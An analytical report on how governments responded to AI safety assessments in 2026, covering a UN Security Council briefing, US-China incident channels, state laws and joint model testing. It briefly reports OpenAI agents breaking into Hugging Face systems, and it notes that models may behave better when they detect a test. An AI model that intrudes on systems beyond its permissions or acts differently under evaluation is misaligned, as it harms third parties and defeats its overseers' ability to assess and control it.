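On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a briefing on the most advanced AI. It was the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Two days earlier, the UN panel had published its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

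Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told ambassadors that the agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that states comply. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, and warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

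All four speakers wanted better international reporting of AI incidents, even though Delangue, whose company had been the victim, is much more sceptical of frightening accounts of AI than Bengio is.

The governments disagreed about what should follow. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to the Chinese state news agency report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary called for transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. Russia's delegate agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

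France had convened a briefing, not a negotiation over a resolution, so there was no outcome text in which to use the panel's work. The panel's brief helped set the subject by giving ministers a common description of a recent incident. But heads of government were already talking about AI. The Center on International Cooperation cites a UN count that found 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

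### What the main governments want

The United States objects mainly to giving international bodies authority over AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*). He saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not yet decided how. At a Washington summit in June 2026, he urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement there in favour of growth.

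China supports international governance of AI, preferably through the UN. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in September 2025 that countries urgently needed a consensus on it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In November 2026, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groups (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

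China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, planned for Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Some participants at the Brookings event thought the organization was more about appearances than commitments. China's support for global rules will be hard to test until someone proposes a specific limit that Chinese companies would have to obey. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) cautiously describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN.

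The European Union made the clearest case for shared assessment. In Geneva, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU has a practical interest in such a baseline because its AI Act already requires regulators to judge which models pose serious risks. But competition affects the EU too. In 2026 it postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, and it joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains.

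Developing countries mostly want access to the technology and the means to use it, which helps explain why governments ranked capacity-building as their first priority before the Geneva meeting. In July, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission of political leaders and executives whose priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Developing countries have joined different groups, with Chile, Panama and El Salvador joining Pax Silica and others joining the Chinese organisation. According to participants at the Brookings event, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the leading American models after the US government delayed the release of one. A government in that position may worry more about losing access to AI than about the dangers described in either report.

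### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

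ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that on 26 September, after a second summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue planned for November. Their negotiations had begun months before four scientists and executives asked the Security Council for better incident reporting on 23 September. The summer's incidents, which both governments could read about in the newspapers, are a likelier influence on the agreement than those speakers.

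On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the US-China AI dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was to advance at a third summit in Shenzhen the following week. On 24 November, after the summit was due to end, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as set for November, so it may have started late.

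### Laws that draw on the reports

The assessments seem to have had more influence on lawmakers than on diplomats. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report certain incidents. Participants at the Brookings event said the reporting requirement drew on the International AI Safety Report and on a report California had commissioned. New York and California have since coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

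The participants, whom Brookings did not name, also said that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. If so, legislators in two rival countries may have borrowed from the same document, but the categories are general enough that Chinese officials could have arrived at them independently. SB 53 is probably the better example, because American state lawmakers had few other sources that set out the evidence on such new risks.

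This kind of borrowing can help governments cooperate later. Two regulators who count the same events can compare their figures, which they could not do under the differing definitions of loss of control. But California and China each passed rules for their own companies, and neither made its rules depend on what the other did.

### Whether the science is too unsettled

One explanation for the modest diplomatic results is that governments cannot agree on limits while experts disagree about the danger. The US-Chinese talks provide some support for this. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the two sides must first settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Without that, they cannot decide which incidents to report, or how quickly. In the Stockholm International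 Peace Research Institute's yearbook, the chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) likewise found that many of the 2025 discussions on AI, peace and security were still about terminology and identifying concerns.

However, disputes over definitions can also result from conflicting interests. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in 2025 they were still arguing over whether the definition should include the word "lethal" and whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select them. Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical disagreements reflect states' interests in how many weapons a future agreement would cover. More research would not settle such an argument. The same could happen with the definition of an AI incident, since a narrow one would spare a government from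 having to report its own companies' failures.

The reasons officials gave also count against this explanation. Kratsios rejected global governance as such, and did not make his objection depend on the probability of a catastrophe. He might change his mind if the UN panel proved that the danger was large, but he did not say at either meeting that he would.

### Whether the reports are too new

Governments had very little time to absorb each report before the meeting that followed it.

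| Meeting | Latest assessment | Time since its release |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | 12 days |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second full edition | 13 days |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | UN panel's *Preliminary Report* | 5 days |
| Security Council, September 2026 | UN panel's brief on the OpenAI agents | 2 days |

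Diplomats usually draft a summit statement well before the leaders arrive, so they could hardly have based one on a report that was a few days old. Other cases suggest that assessments need some time to take effect. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC published its first report, and California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, about eight months after the first full edition of the AI report.

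Governments had already had the interim report for nine months by the time of the Paris summit. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second, even though the series had become more familiar. Time alone will probably not reverse that, but it could still matter a great deal for countries with no settled position. The UN panel had existed for only seven months when Bengio addressed the council.

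### Whether rival states would resist limits anyway

Some of the evidence for this explanation comes directly from Trump. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". The laboratory experiments did not include this incentive to get ahead of others.

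Smaller competitors have behaved similarly. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI, although it had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. French officials had received no new evidence in that time that AI was safe, but investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company. Kraus suggests that France changed its position partly because it wanted to protect such companies and because the industry lobbied for the change.

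The United States and China did agree on an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, which also fits this pattern. Neither measure slows either country down, and each would benefit both by making it less likely that one government mistakes an accident for an attack.

Rivals can still agree on some limits. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would lose from an accidental nuclear war, and neither gains much by letting a machine make the decision. The agreement also shows how much depends on who governs. Trump's opposition to international rules on AI is part of a broader distrust of international bodies, which had already led him to take the United States out of the WHO. A later president might therefore accept more rules even if the rivalry with China stayed the same.

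Resistance to limits is the best-supported explanation for the absence of binding commitments, because officials have openly opposed limits and the few existing agreements are consistent with that. The newness of the reports better explains why diplomats used them so little. Unsettled science matters most for the next practical step, a channel for serious incidents, because it requires a definition of "serious".

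Governments may also lack the staff to carry out what their leaders agree on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) discuss the stalled 2024 Geneva talks in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want both delegations to combine senior officials with technical experts, and the talks to stick to shared technical risks.

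### Joint testing as another route

Governments can also establish common facts by testing AI systems together. The national AI safety institutes formed a network for this purpose in November 2024. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models. Later, institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.

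A joint test produces a narrower result than an expert report, but a sceptical government can repeat it, much as laboratories in Thailand and Japan could check the coronavirus's genome. The testers also have to agree on what to measure and how to score it, which gives them some of the shared ways of judging validity that AI experts otherwise lack. Llama was a convenient choice because anyone can download it, but the institutes depend on companies for access to most leading models. In the United States, companies provide this access voluntarily, although the government's testing centre has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

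Joint tests can't show which forecasts are right, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. The institutes are not neutral either. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and, as Kraus notes, also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign officials may reasonably wonder whether the institute would publicise a serious fault in an American model.

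A government can also accept another's technical claim without a joint test if its own specialists can judge it. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms now in use, and that the agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

However, Britain and the United States are close allies that routinely share secrets, and China was not a founding member of the testing network. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, so there are now two separate efforts. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent described could connect them. American and Chinese testers would probably have to run the same test on the same model to produce a result that both governments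 trusted. They might start with a model that anyone can download, so that neither side had to open its companies' systems to the other.
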